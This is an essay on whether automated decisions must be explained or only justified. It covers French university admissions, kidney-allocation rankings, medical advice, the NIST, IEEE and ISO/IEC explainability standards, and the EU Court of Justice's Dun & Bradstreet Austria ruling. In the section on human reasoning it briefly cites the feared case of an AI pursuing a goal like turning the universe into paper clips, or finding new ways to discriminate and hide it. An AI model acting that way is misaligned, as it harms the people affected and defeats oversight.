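The first verdict is too harsh on the ministry. Tajouri and colleagues define an explanation as a factual account of the process that led to a decision. A correct description of the matching algorithm fits that definition, even if few applicants ask how the algorithm works. They use the recipient's opinion to decide what counts as an explanation, but by their own definition it should only affect whether the explanation is useful.

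The changes for 2027 may not help much. Yaktu's *Le gouvernement veut transformer Parcoursup avant de le remplacer en 2028* (2026) reports that courses will have to give more detail about their criteria and that applicants will be able to ask why a course refused them, which they can already do. Boero's *Les lycéens ont gagné* (2026) reports instead that the platform will have to explain every refusal. That would be a real change, because applicants who wouldn't think to ask would also get reasons.

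### What affected people ask for

Kolářová and Schmude argue that people tend to see an automated system as carrying out the intentions of the institution behind it. People therefore want to know what the institution is trying to achieve and whether it is entitled to, and they can't learn this from explanations of how a model weighs its inputs. Kolářová and Schmude also argue that people who know the institution's aims and values can decide whether to accept a decision or how to contest it, and that institutions are easier to hold to account when they have to state their aims.

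Kolářová and Schmude give the example of a system that the Austrian employment service planned to use to rate jobseekers' prospects, until Austria halted it in 2020. One sample sheet covers whether a wrong rating could harm a jobseeker, with arguments on both sides. Another lists the ethical principles that the service said it had followed, and they suggest adding a sheet on whether it did. A French psychology department could write similar sheets about its use of grades. Its head told Allouch and Espagno-Abadie that relying on grades rather than motivation was "more practical and more protective for teaching teams", a reason that applicants might not like but could argue with.

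There is less evidence that people want such information than the argument suggests. Kolářová and Schmude cite research that lists fairness, consent and ethics among the concerns of people affected by automated decisions. They also cite workshops in which public-sector end-users needed social norms and cultural values to judge whether an AI system matched their own values. But they acknowledge that existing collections of people's information needs don't separate facts about a system from the reasons for using it.

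Their most concrete example is a project by Lee and colleagues (2019), who worked with the people affected to design an algorithm for distributing donated food. Participants chose how much weight to give values such as need and travel time, and became more willing to accept decisions that sent the food elsewhere. But they had helped set the priorities, so this doesn't show that reading about somebody else's priorities would have the same effect.

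According to Tajouri and colleagues, refused applicants in France mostly ask for both an explanation and a justification. They also want to speak to the people who run the course to persuade them. This is partly a request for another decision, which better information about the first one wouldn't satisfy.

### When the audience is wrong

People can accept bad reasons. Tajouri and colleagues give the example of a company whose software rejects job applicants from outside an affluent neighbourhood. The company says it hires locally to support the local economy and strengthen community ties, but it may want to exclude people from poorer or more ethnically diverse areas. If the rejected candidates believe the company, its justification passes the test of acceptance, whereas it would fail if the company admitted such a motive. Kolářová and Schmude also warn that institutions can tune justifications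 to satisfy readers without telling them anything true, and that people more easily accept what confirms their views. They therefore want justifications to come with explanations that document the facts.

People can also reject good reasons. Many French applicants and their parents believe that a good student deserves a place on the course of her choice. If 1,000 good students apply for 100 places, the course must refuse 900 under any criteria, and even the best reasons may not persuade someone who thinks she earned a place. In *Parcoursup*, written for the French computing society, Alayrangues (2026) describes the platform as a focus for discontent with the whole transition from school to higher education. Adamson and Corbet report that students have demanded 250,000 more places and the government has offered 15,000. Applicants may be right to reject the government's reasons for the shortage,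 but a course director with no places left can still have a good reason to refuse them.

Recipients may also disagree about whether a reason is acceptable. French universities reserve some places for students on means-tested scholarships. A scholarship holder may find this fair, while a refused applicant with higher marks may not. For simplicity, Tajouri and colleagues consider one person who gives reasons and one who receives them, so they don't settle whose acceptance should count.

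Counting complaints would give more weight to confident students. Appeals come especially from very good students, and even more so from those with well-educated, upper-class parents. In a 2019 survey, 27 per cent of students called the platform unfair. Few of them can have been part of a formal appeal, so nobody learns from the appeals which reasons the rest would accept.

### A reasonable applicant

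A possible reply comes from Tajouri and colleagues' own description of a good justification for refusing a loan, which offers reasons a reasonable person could accept even if she disagrees with the outcome. They also cite a view of accountability that Binns takes from Habermas and the political philosopher John Rawls, in which reasons should rest on standards all members of a democratic society could reasonably accept. Perelman likewise distinguished persuading a particular group from convincing what he called the universal audience, made up of all reasonable people.

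An idealized audience makes both kinds of mistake less likely. A reasonable candidate who knew why the company filtered addresses would reject its appeal to community ties, and a reasonable applicant would see that a course with 100 places can't admit 1,000 people. But the candidate has to know the company's real motive, so someone must first establish how the decision was made. Philosophers who think that a justification doesn't require an explanation would need another way to judge the reasons.

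The idealization also makes the standard harder to apply, because nobody can survey idealized, reasonable applicants. Most of Tajouri and colleagues' evidence against the French system consists of complaints from actual applicants, parents and teachers. To show that the system fails the idealized test, they would have to argue that a reasonable applicant would complain too. This is easy to argue about a master's course that hides its use of grades, but harder to argue about a bachelor's course that states its criteria, follows them and runs out of places.

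Somebody also has to decide which objections are reasonable. If the university decides, it can dismiss the applicant's objection as unreasonable, and she loses the say that the standard was supposed to give her. A court or an outside panel would be more independent, but it would still need some view of what makes a reason good. It could then use that view to judge the university's reasons directly, without asking whether a reasonable applicant would accept them.

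The best reason to consult real applicants is that they know things the commission doesn't. An applicant might explain that her marks fell during a year of illness, and a reasonable person would want to hear that before endorsing the refusal. Tajouri and colleagues favour dialogue for decisions like these, particularly when the two sides' interests diverge, but they recognize that French universities are short of staff. For a single department, 1,000 requests at 15 minutes each would take one person 250 hours, or about seven French working weeks.

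They suggest developing technical tools to support the dialogue. If universities judged such a program by how many applicants stopped objecting, its developers would have an incentive to make its answers persuasive rather than true. The program would also need a way to send a file back to the commission, because otherwise an applicant could refute the reasons for a rejection and still not be admitted.

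## Organ allocation and the case for justifying without explaining

Babic and colleagues think that an institution can justify a decision to the person affected without knowing what produced it. Their main example is a program that ranks patients waiting for a kidney when there aren't enough kidneys. The program is a black box, so nobody can follow how it gets from a patient's records to a place in the queue. Tom, a patient near the bottom, demands to know why he is there.

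### What the hospital can tell Tom

If Tom asks for an explanation, he expects to hear what actually determined his place in the ranking, which Babic and colleagues call a motivating reason. Post-hoc methods are meant to supply one, but they derive it from a simpler model that fits his case and may not fit other patients. Babic and colleagues regard the result as a rationalisation and conclude that nobody can give Tom the motivating reason for a black box's ranking.

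A justification needs only normative reasons, and people can work those out without knowing how the program works. They can ask how badly Tom needs a kidney, how likely a transplant is to succeed, whether he could cope with major surgery, and how many years of good health he would gain compared with other patients. They can also insist on limits that hold whatever the benefits, such as never counting a patient's race or religion. If Tom's place is justified by these standards, the hospital can justify it to him, even if the program arrived at it in a different way. On this view, people can trust a reliable and justifiable model that nobody can explain.

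Babic and colleagues also describe a queue of 100 patients that would be very hard to justify. The program puts all 50 white patients, who are aged 51 to 60 and in poor health, ahead of the 50 Black patients, who are aged 21 to 30 and in good health. Tom, who is Black, is in 57th place. Someone might still defend the ranking by saying that coin flips decided it and that a neutral procedure is fair whatever the outcome. Babic and colleagues think chance could be an acceptable way to distribute scarce vaccines in an emergency, but not organs in ordinary circumstances. They don't settle whether a justification should appeal to the process, the outcomes or both.

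That choice affects how much the hospital needs to know. Fair coin flips would put all 50 white patients first about once in 10²⁹ queues, so Tom would have good reason to doubt that the hospital used them. To convince him, the hospital would have to show how it produced the ranking. A justification therefore needs a true account of the process unless it appeals only to outcomes.

### Painkillers, sports cars and appeal courts

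Paracetamol has relieved pain for decades, although researchers still don't fully understand how it works. People trust it because of clinical trials and because they believe regulators care about safety. Babic and colleagues conclude from this that trust doesn't require understanding. They are right about painkillers, since relieving a headache through an unknown pathway doesn't wrong the patient, but a program can wrong Tom by marking him down for his race.

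Understanding doesn't guarantee trust either. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent rule for allocating organs that weighs all the accepted factors properly but also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood this rule would trust it less, but patients would have learned something they needed to know from the explanation. If the same penalty were hidden in a black box, an auditor who looked only at outcomes would have to think of comparing drivers of red sports cars with everyone else to find it.

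Babic and colleagues also compare justification with an appeal. An American federal appeals court generally accepts the trial court's findings of fact and checks whether the judge made legal errors, without asking what really moved her. Even if she used to be a prosecutor and the appeal judges suspect that she favours the police, they review only the reasons in her opinion. Several legal routes can lead to the same decision, and the judge herself may not know what moved her.

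In a note, Babic and colleagues make an exception for a judge who took a bribe, but this exception is hard to limit to bribery. The bribed judge may have written a flawless opinion, so if the bribe matters, a bad motive can spoil a decision that good reasons support. Race could spoil Tom's ranking in the same way, and nobody would know without checking what the program used. Courts sometimes check whether stated reasons are the real ones. In Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), the US Supreme Court rejected as contrived the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census.

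Another difference is that the trial judge writes the opinion that the appeals court reviews, while in Tom's case hospital staff have to find reasons for a ranking they didn't make. Babic and colleagues still see value in requiring stated reasons for sensitive decisions about scarce resources, because they give critics something to attack. Tom can attack a bad reason, but he can't tell whether a good one had anything to do with his place in the ranking.

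### A treatment that fits the patient

Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, make a related argument about medical advice. In their example, Alice has advanced cancer and wants to live to see her granddaughter born in six months. A program designed to maximise quality-adjusted life years, which combine length and quality of life, recommends palliative care. Her doctor would have chosen chemotherapy, but he knows that the program does better than doctors on average. He can't tell whether its recommendation reflects something he missed or fails to account for Alice's wish to see her granddaughter born.

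Muralidharan and colleagues propose a second program that generates reasons for the first one's recommendation. One reason might be that chemotherapy would give Alice only six more months and moderately reduce her comfort. The doctor checks the medical claims, Alice replies that six months is exactly what she wants, and they choose chemotherapy. The second program's reasons only have to give Alice and her doctor something to test against her values, even if they don't match how the first program reached its recommendation.

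Savulescu is an author of both papers, but the proposals differ. Tom's ranking must fit the moral commitments of his society, while Alice's treatment must fit her own values. Muralidharan and colleagues would let a machine draft the justification, whereas Babic and colleagues want people to do the moral reasoning. Babic and colleagues object to relying on post-hoc explanations because they are inaccurate, while Muralidharan and colleagues argue that even an accurate one would usually give the patient the wrong information.

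In one example, a program recommends palliative care to a patient called Hal, largely because he plays badminton, which happened to correlate with that recommendation in its training data. Given this accurate explanation, Hal thinks the reason is absurd and chooses chemotherapy. He ends up worse off, because palliative care did suit him. He loves food, and chemotherapy brings nausea, mouth sores and a poor appetite in exchange for six more months of life. If he had heard this reason instead, he could have chosen well.

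We know Hal chose badly only because the example stipulates it. To Hal, the badminton is a sign that the program may be wrong about him. The second program doesn't remove this doubt, because its job is to find reasons for whatever the first one recommends, and it could probably have found some for chemotherapy. Muralidharan and colleagues think a doctor may withhold irrelevant information that would distract or alienate a patient. Badminton is irrelevant to whether palliative care suits Hal, but it is relevant to how far he should rely on the program.

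Defenders of justifying without explaining have a better reply to patients who feel alienated by advice with a silly origin. A Kantian and a utilitarian can both support abolishing slavery while finding each other's reasons irrelevant. Similarly, if Hal and his doctor choose palliative care for good reasons, those are the reasons for the decision, whatever produced the advice. This reply works because Hal and his doctor make the decision themselves. If the hospital simply follows the program's ranking of transplant patients, whatever determined the ranking also determined Tom's place in it, and finding better reasons later can't change that.

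Muralidharan and colleagues leave open whether justifiability should replace transparency or add to it. In *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, Nord-Bronzyk, Ng and colleagues (2026) recommend that regulators be able to judge medical tools by their justifiability when nobody can explain how the tools work. But they confine this argument to trust and the patient's experience, and accept that explanations also serve auditing, error analysis, contestability and legal accountability. Tom wants to contest his ranking, so their recommendation does little to help the hospital answer him.

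### The person who has to answer for the decision

The hospital could treat the ranking as advice and put an official in charge of the final decision. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that such an official often needs the system's motivating reasons. They use the term for any information that helped determine the output, without assuming the system is aware of it.

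Baum and colleagues start their argument from blame. When a fully automated system discriminates, there may be nobody to blame, because its developers may have had no way to foresee that particular output. A human decision-maker may not be to blame either, because people are directly responsible only for what they are in a position to know they are doing. Someone who turns on a light and unforeseeably electrocutes a neighbour may be responsible for turning on the light, but not for the electrocution. Baum and colleagues apply this to Herbert, a hiring manager who rejects a Black woman called April on the advice of an accredited system. If the system marked her down for her race and gender and he had no way to find out, he knows that he is rejecting her but not that he is discriminating against her, so he isn't to blame for the discrimination.

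Herbert needs reasons most when he and the system disagree. He ranks April among the top three applicants because of her experience, her grades at Yale and her foreign language skills, but the system leaves her out. It may be biased, or it may have detected that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so his choice is arbitrary whether he follows the system or not. If he knew its reasons, he could check whether it had relied on a wrong fact or had weighed the same facts differently.

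Herbert would also need to know what part each fact played in the decision. Suppose April got into Yale after her mother bribed the university, and he learns that the system would have recommended her if there had been no bribe. The bribe might count against April's character, or it might only cancel the value of her degree. Herbert could accept one of these reasons and reject the other, but this doesn't tell him which one the system relied on.

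Babic and colleagues could advise Herbert to go by the system's track record. Baum and colleagues accept that this sometimes works. But Herbert's own record may be just as good, and it can be hard to establish whether he or the system has picked the best applicants. A list of normative reasons against April wouldn't settle the disagreement either, because Herbert already has normative reasons in her favour and wants to know what counted against her in the system's assessment.

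Baum and colleagues admit that a neural network may have no reasons that people could grasp. They suggest approximating its reasons with a simpler model, the kind of method that Babic and colleagues reject, and point out that people's explanations of their own actions are approximations too. A rough account could be useful to Herbert. If it cited April's university, hobbies and postcode, he might suspect that these details stood in for race, and he might then compare her with similar applicants. But one that left out the postcode could reassure him when he ought to be suspicious.

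Normative reasons are also incomplete when the dispute is about degree. Babic and colleagues discuss Robbins's argument that anyone who already knows which considerations are acceptable doesn't need a machine-learning model. They reply that people can agree on the considerations without knowing how to combine them. A law school might decide to use only college grades and a test score, and let a model find the best combination. By the same reasoning, the hospital can defend its criteria to Tom but can't tell him why they put him 57th and not 37th, because it would have to give the patient in 37th place the same defence.

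### A sound queue with a forbidden factor in it

Suppose the hospital has 50 kidneys and Tom is again 57th, but the queue as a whole now looks right. Patients in greater need generally come first, the transplants succeed, and Black and white patients with similar needs do equally well on average. But the program lowered Tom's place because of his race. Otherwise he would have been 45th and received a kidney. The program also moved another Black patient up, so the problem doesn't show in the totals.

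The good overall pattern could justify the hospital's use of the program, at least until somebody discovered the flaw, but it can't justify refusing Tom. A rule that race must never count protects each patient individually, so another patient's good luck doesn't compensate Tom. Babic and colleagues describe this rule as one that people may want to keep regardless of its consequences, so good consequences can't excuse breaking it. Checking whether the hospital kept the rule requires finding out whether race affected Tom's place, which is already part of an explanation.

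The hospital might look for other grounds that would put Tom 57th, such as giving more weight to age. Several ways of weighing need against benefit are defensible, and one may well produce this result. But the hospital would have to apply the same weights to all 100 patients, and someone now in the top 50 might then lose a kidney. If it applies them only to Tom, it is rationalising. Babic and colleagues object to something similar in an example about flu. Officials treat the sickest patients, find that most of them are white, and switch to treating the poorest, which balances the totals. The final numbers look fair, but the officials should at least be open about the switch, and they may have to justify it.

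In another version of the flu example, Black patients are four times as likely as white patients to be refused treatment. The rule of treating the sickest is still justified if the white patients are sicker, but it may not be if doctors are failing to recognise how sick the Black patients are. We can't tell which is true by counting refusals, so even a justification based on outcomes may need an account of what caused those outcomes.

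If ignoring race would only have moved Tom from 57th to 53rd, he would still not have received one of the 50 kidneys. The hospital can then justify refusing him on the permitted grounds, provided it admits what the program did. He can still complain that the program treated him worse because of his race, but he has no claim to a kidney. To tell this case from one where his race lost him a kidney, the hospital needs to know where he would have ranked if race had played no part. That takes much less than a full understanding of the program, but more than a list of good reasons for the ranking.

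Tom may also want to know whether he can do anything about his place. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, argues that opaque algorithms can threaten people's autonomy even when they are reliable and fair. If Tom's weight lowered his place, he could try to lose some, but he wouldn't know to do so if the justification covered only need and fairness.

### People also make up reasons

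Defenders of opaque systems often reply that human decisions are no better. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive, sometimes secretly swapping the photographs before asking for reasons. People missed most of the swaps, and some praised details, such as earrings, that appeared only on the face they had rejected.

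These experiments show that people can be sincerely wrong about their own reasons. But the stakes were trivial and the shoppers were choosing between identical stockings, so the results don't tell us how often this happens when a surgeon applies written criteria to a patient she has examined.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that much human decision-making is opaque. They worry that automated decisions face an unrealistically high standard, possibly because people overestimate how transparent human decision-makers can be. Bonezzi and colleagues, whose research Young (2022) describes for the British Psychological Society, similarly think people demand more transparency from algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

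Hill argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that even if AI systems are as transparent as people, it doesn't follow that the same standard should apply to both. The hidden processes behind human decisions evolved slowly and are similar from person to person, so we know roughly what to expect. AI systems learn from different data, pursue different goals and change quickly. In Hill's most extreme example, no human would decide to turn the universe into paper clips, but some researchers fear that an AI might. A more everyday worry is that AI will find new ways to discriminate and to hide it. Hal's badminton is a milder case. Few doctors would choose a cancer treatment based on the patient's sport, so few patients would think to ask about it.

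Hill also calls the human processes safe, which is too generous because familiar prejudices do great harm. The argument is stronger on predictability. Critics know to check a surgeon's decisions for racial bias, but they can't list in advance everything a model might have picked up. Hill accepts that this difference might disappear if people had long observed a single, slowly changing kind of AI.

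*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (2022) offers another reply. People who give reasons often go on to act in ways that fit them. If a surgeon tells Tom that his chances of surviving the operation decided his place, later patients can hold her to that standard, even if she actually decided on some other basis. But a program that writes justifications for a separate ranking program doesn't affect the next ranking. The hospital could instead commit itself to correcting the ranking program whenever it departs from the reasons given to patients, but it would then have to check what the rankings depend on.

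## The four principles of the US standards institute

If a hospital promises to correct its ranking program whenever the program departs from the stated reasons, it needs a way to tell whether an explanation is accurate. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made accuracy one of its four principles for explainable AI. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) set out the principles in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* after a public workshop and a round of comments on a draft.

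The principles are voluntary. NIST released the 2020 draft to start a conversation about what people should expect from decision-making machines, and it still presents the September 2021 report as the final version. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a broader guide to the risks of AI, is also voluntary. NIST is now revising that framework. In a July 2025 plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, but not to explainability.

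### What each principle demands

The explanation principle requires only that a system supply evidence or reasons for an output, such as a refused loan, or for the process that produced it. It sets no standard of quality, so even a false or unintelligible reason satisfies it.

An explanation is meaningful if its intended audience understands it. Whether they understand it depends on what they already know and what they want the explanation for, and this changes as they get used to a system.

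Explanation accuracy requires an explanation to correctly describe how the system reached its output, which is close to what Jacovi and Goldberg call faithfulness. Phillips and colleagues distinguish it from decision accuracy, which is whether the system's answer is right. A system can have either kind of accuracy without the other.

Under the knowledge limits principle, a system should operate only in the conditions its developers designed it for, and only when its confidence is high enough. A bird-identification program that receives a photograph of an apple should report that it found no bird. If the photograph shows a blurry bird, the program should report that the image is too poor to identify the species.

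### Four replies to Marta

Marta's loan application scored 580, 20 points too few, after a deduction of 40 for her postcode, and the model never received her debt repayments. The bank could send her any of these replies:

| Reply | Gives a reason | Meaningful to Marta | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We can't offer you a loan." | no | – | – |
| "Your debt repayments are too high." | yes | yes | no |
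| A printout of the model's formula and her coded inputs | yes | no | yes |
| "Your postcode took 40 points off your score. Without that, you would have passed." | yes | yes | yes |

If NIST had stopped after its first two principles, the debt letter would pass.

The knowledge limits principle applies to the model, not to the letter. Suppose the bank built the model from records of loans under €10,000, and Marta asked for €30,000. The model should not have scored her, and a member of staff should have assessed her application. The postcode letter would still describe her score correctly, but the score would be no basis for refusing her. Marta couldn't discover this from any of the four replies. She would need to know what data the bank used to build the model, which Phillips and colleagues count as part of the process that an explanation can cover.

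### When a clear explanation leaves something out

A detailed, accurate explanation can be useless to most people, who may need a shorter one that leaves things out. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a neuroscience professor who describes a finding to a colleague in full technical detail, to undergraduates in its main points, and to friends in another way. Their other example is the alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which omits the forecasters' reasons for issuing it. The alert might score poorly on accuracy, but people need to understand it at once.

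The conflict hardly arises with Marta's model, because the bank could list her three inputs and the points for each in three lines. But suppose the bank switches to a model with 100 inputs whose effects depend on one another, and this model deducts the 40 points only from people who earn less than €2,500 a month. Marta earns €2,400. The postcode letter would still be true, but she would want to know that a raise of €100 would remove the deduction. The bank can add a sentence about that, but a letter with a sentence for each of the 4,950 possible pairs of inputs would be too long to expect her to read.

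Extra detail can also make an explanation harder to use. Phillips and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people tried to predict the outputs of models that estimate house prices. People could do better with less information about the model, perhaps because the extra information overloaded them. Human experts also have trouble making themselves understood. Research has found that most of the ways forensic scientists explain evidence to juries are misleading or confusing.

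Some detail therefore has to go, and Phillips and colleagues allow for this by leaving the measure of accuracy flexible. But they treat omissions and errors as the same kind of shortfall. The bank could produce the postcode letter by deleting most of a full account of the scoring, but not the debt letter, because Marta's debts played no part in the scoring.

Leaving out true details can also mislead. Suppose that in the original model, another €200 a month would have earned Marta the missing 20 points. The bank could write that her income was €200 a month too low. This is true, easy to understand and gives her something to aim for, but it hides the deduction she has the best grounds to dispute. Phillips and colleagues quote Adrian Weller, who thinks a faithful explanation must convey a true understanding "without hiding important details" and admits that this is hard to define precisely.

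The important details depend on whether Marta wants to reapply or contest the refusal. If the bank has to guess, it should include whatever she might dispute, because she can ask later how to improve her chances but won't ask about a deduction she has never heard of.

A conversation would reduce the need to guess. In 2021, Phillips and colleagues knew of no system that could discuss its output with someone and ask them questions. Chatbots have since made such conversations ordinary, so a bank could start with a short answer and give Marta more detail when she asks. Every further answer would also have to be accurate. The bank might want to limit her questions, because Phillips and colleagues warn that someone who collects enough explanations could work out a company's trade secrets.

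### No agreed measure of accuracy

Phillips and colleagues review many tests of explanation accuracy but don't choose one or set a pass mark. Some researchers treat the explanation as a small model and count how often its output matches the system's. Others change or delete the inputs that the explanation identifies as important and check whether the system's output changes.

These tests could give different results for the debt letter. Suppose a simple rule, refusing anyone whose repayments exceed 40 per cent of income, gives the same result as the bank's model in 95 of 100 past applications. This could happen if people in the low-scoring postcodes also tend to have heavy debts. Judged by how often the results match, the debt explanation is 95 per cent accurate. But if the bank changed Marta's repayments to zero, her score would still be 580.

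Phillips and colleagues cite Lakkaraju and Bastani's warning that an explanation can reproduce a system's predictions and still mislead people about the system. Yet a bank that reported the 95 per cent figure would break no NIST rule. The fourth principle is even harder to check, because Phillips and colleagues found too little research on testing knowledge limits to review.

### Levels of transparency

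The IEEE, an engineers' association that also publishes technical standards, took a stricter approach in *Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, also known as IEEE 7001. It approved the standard in December 2021, published it in March 2022 and still lists it as active. The standard covers software as well as robots, and it mentions a credit-scoring system whose mistake prevents someone from getting a loan. Its general principle is that people should always be able to understand why and how a system behaved as it did.

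NIST offers principles, whereas IEEE sets requirements that a system either meets or doesn't. Winfield and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft that they worked on. It has separate scales for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. For robots, Winfield and colleagues summarise two of the scales like this:

| Level | Users get | Accident investigators get |
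|---|---|---|
| 1 | a manual on how the robot will behave | a recording of the robot's surroundings |
| 2 | an interactive version of the manual | a log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
| 3 | an answer to "why did you just do that?" | a log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | an answer to "what would you do if…?" | a log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
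| 5 | (not defined) | tools for visualising the log |

Level 4 for investigators would be the most useful to a critic like Marta. If the bank's system had logged the 40-point deduction when it scored her, an investigator could compare the log with the debt letter and see that the letter was false. Langley wanted machines to keep this kind of record.

It isn't clear where Marta belongs in this scheme, because the bank's loan officer uses the system and Marta doesn't. If she counts as a member of the public, the first level entitles her to know that she is dealing with a machine, and higher levels add warnings and information about the data it collects. None of this tells her why the bank refused her. It may not be what most people want first, either. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) found that, for generative AI, a third of policymakers made it a priority to disclose that AI was involved,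 compared with only 13 to 15 per cent of users and developers. Users also wanted to know whether they could trust the organisation behind the system.

A system can comply with the draft by reaching level 1 for just one group, so a bank could comply by giving its loan officers a manual. Winfield and colleagues think it would be misleading to call a system compliant without listing its level for each group, and they want an assessment of possible harms to determine which levels the system needs. A bank that followed this advice would struggle to defend a manual as enough.

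The draft also defines transparency as honest information that is relevant to the causes of a decision and meaningful to the person receiving it. The debt letter doesn't meet this definition because it gives a false cause. But an assessor only has to check whether each required feature is present, and Winfield and colleagues don't describe a way to measure whether the answers to "why did you just do that?" are true. The feature a bank installs could give every applicant the wrong reason until somebody checked the logs.

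### Rationales and justifications

The newest of these documents is *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models*, a technical specification (TS 6254) that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in September 2025. It describes explanation methods and gives guidance on choosing among them. Unlike IEEE's scheme, it lists the subjects of AI systems, such as Marta, as a group with their own objectives. It costs 204 Swiss francs, whereas IEEE's standard is free.

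ISO/IEC define explainability as a property that lets a given audience understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. Their draft from March 2025 divides these reasons into rationales and justifications. A rationale is the information on which the system based its decision, or the system's analysis of that information. A justification is information that would be enough to reach the decision, whether or not it actually affected the system's choice. An explanation can express a rationale or a justification.

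The distinction is useful, but the bank could use these definitions to defend the debt letter. Under its policy, repayments of 46 per cent are enough to choose a refusal, so the bank could call the letter a justification and therefore an explanation. Marta could reply that her debts can't be a reason for the model's behaviour because the model never received them. The definitions would help her more if they also required the bank to say which kind of reason it was giving.

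The draft also uses "justification" in a weaker sense than the ordinary one, because a reason can be sufficient for a decision without being a good reason. The 40-point deduction, together with Marta's other inputs, is sufficient for a refusal whether or not a lender should hold people's postcodes against them.

For accuracy, the draft defines "behavioural accuracy" as how closely the outcomes an explanation leads to match the system's actual decisions. This resembles the test that counts matches, so the debt explanation could again score 95 per cent. The draft lists excessive persuasion as a concern, and the published specification has a section on evaluating explanation tools. But a lender needs more than behavioural accuracy to show that its letters give the real reasons.

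### Whether the reasons have to be good

All three documents deal mainly with the first question a critic can ask: what reason was the decision based on? None of them requires the reason to be good, or requires the decision-maker to answer objections to it. If the model was working within its limits, the postcode letter could fully meet NIST's principles and Marta could still have a strong case against the bank.

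The ISO/IEC draft comes closest to addressing the second question, because it lists ensuring that a decision "was taken for the right reasons" as one purpose of explainability. That requires a rationale and a norm to judge it by, but the draft's definitions supply no norm. IEEE's scale for lawyers comes closest to addressing the third question. At level 2, the developer must have assessed the system's ethical risks and be able to show lawyers the assessment. Winfield and colleagues give the example of a robot teddy bear whose assessment includes the risk that a child will believe the toy cares about them. A bank's assessment might include the risk that postcodes stand in for race. Such an assessment would show that the bank had thought of the objection, but not that it had a good answer.

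These gaps can reasonably be defended, because IEEE's standard has to cover teddy bears, hospital vacuum cleaners and loan systems, and could hardly list the acceptable reasons for every decision they make. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* goes further, arguing that no single standard can serve all the users and uses of generative AI, and that trying to write one will probably favour the most powerful group, such as developers. That is a good argument for letting the content of explanations vary, but Marta, her loan officer and an auditor all need the reasons they receive to be true. If they are, Marta can look to credit law or the bank's own policy for a norm and argue that the postcode deduction breaks it.

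## Dun & Bradstreet Austria and the legal right to an explanation

Unlike a voluntary standard, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is binding on banks, and it gives people the right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The leading case on what the explanation must contain began with a mobile phone contract that cost €10 a month.

In the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a contract because an automated credit assessment had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The operator had bought the assessment from Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B). CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to tell her how its assessment worked. D&B went to court, arguing that it had told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret. It had told her, among other things, that it gave certain socio-demographic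 data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that the information D&B had given CK didn't enable her to understand how it had arrived at her score.

D&B gave her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had complied, so CK sued again. The Vienna Administrative Court then noticed that D&B's information didn't fit the refusal, because it gave CK a very good credit standing while the company's assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The judges worried that the right to information would be worthless if companies could give people false information. They asked the EU's Court of Justice what information D&B had to give her.

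### Neither a formula nor a list of steps

The Vienna judges had already asked an expert what D&B would have to disclose at a minimum. The expert's list is easier to follow if we apply it to Marta, whose bank refused her a loan after her postcode cost her 40 points:

| The expert's list | In Marta's case |
|---|---|
| The personal data behind each factor | her income, her years in the job and her postcode |
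| The mathematical formula | the rule for turning these into a score |
| The value she received for each factor | minus 40 for the postcode, and her points for the other two |
| The ranges of data that receive the same value | which other postcodes also lose 40 points |

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that D&B must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" when it used CK's data to produce her credit profile. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, but a company must still provide an explanation even if its system is complex.

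Lawyers had long disagreed about whether the GDPR gives anyone a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears in the preamble but not in Article 15. The Court found that Article 15 does give "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers how the mechanism works and the result it produced. A general description of credit scoring would therefore not be enough for CK.

According to the judgment, she must be able to understand which of her data D&B used. According to the Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), she must also understand how D&B used them. This addition isn't binding, but it fits the ruling better. Marta could learn that her bank used her income, job and postcode without learning anything about the procedure or why she failed.

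The Court of Justice suggests explaining a credit profile by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. The postcode letter to Marta does this by telling her that she would have passed without the deduction. The Court left the Vienna judges to decide whether such an example would be clear enough for CK. The Court didn't say which example a company should choose, so Marta's bank might prefer to tell her that she would have passed with another €200 a month.

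Another problem is that D&B calculated the score but the operator chose what score was good enough. D&B can tell CK how her score would have changed if she had lived elsewhere, but not whether she would have got the contract, unless it also knows the operator's threshold.

### A right that serves another right

Article 22 protects people from fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

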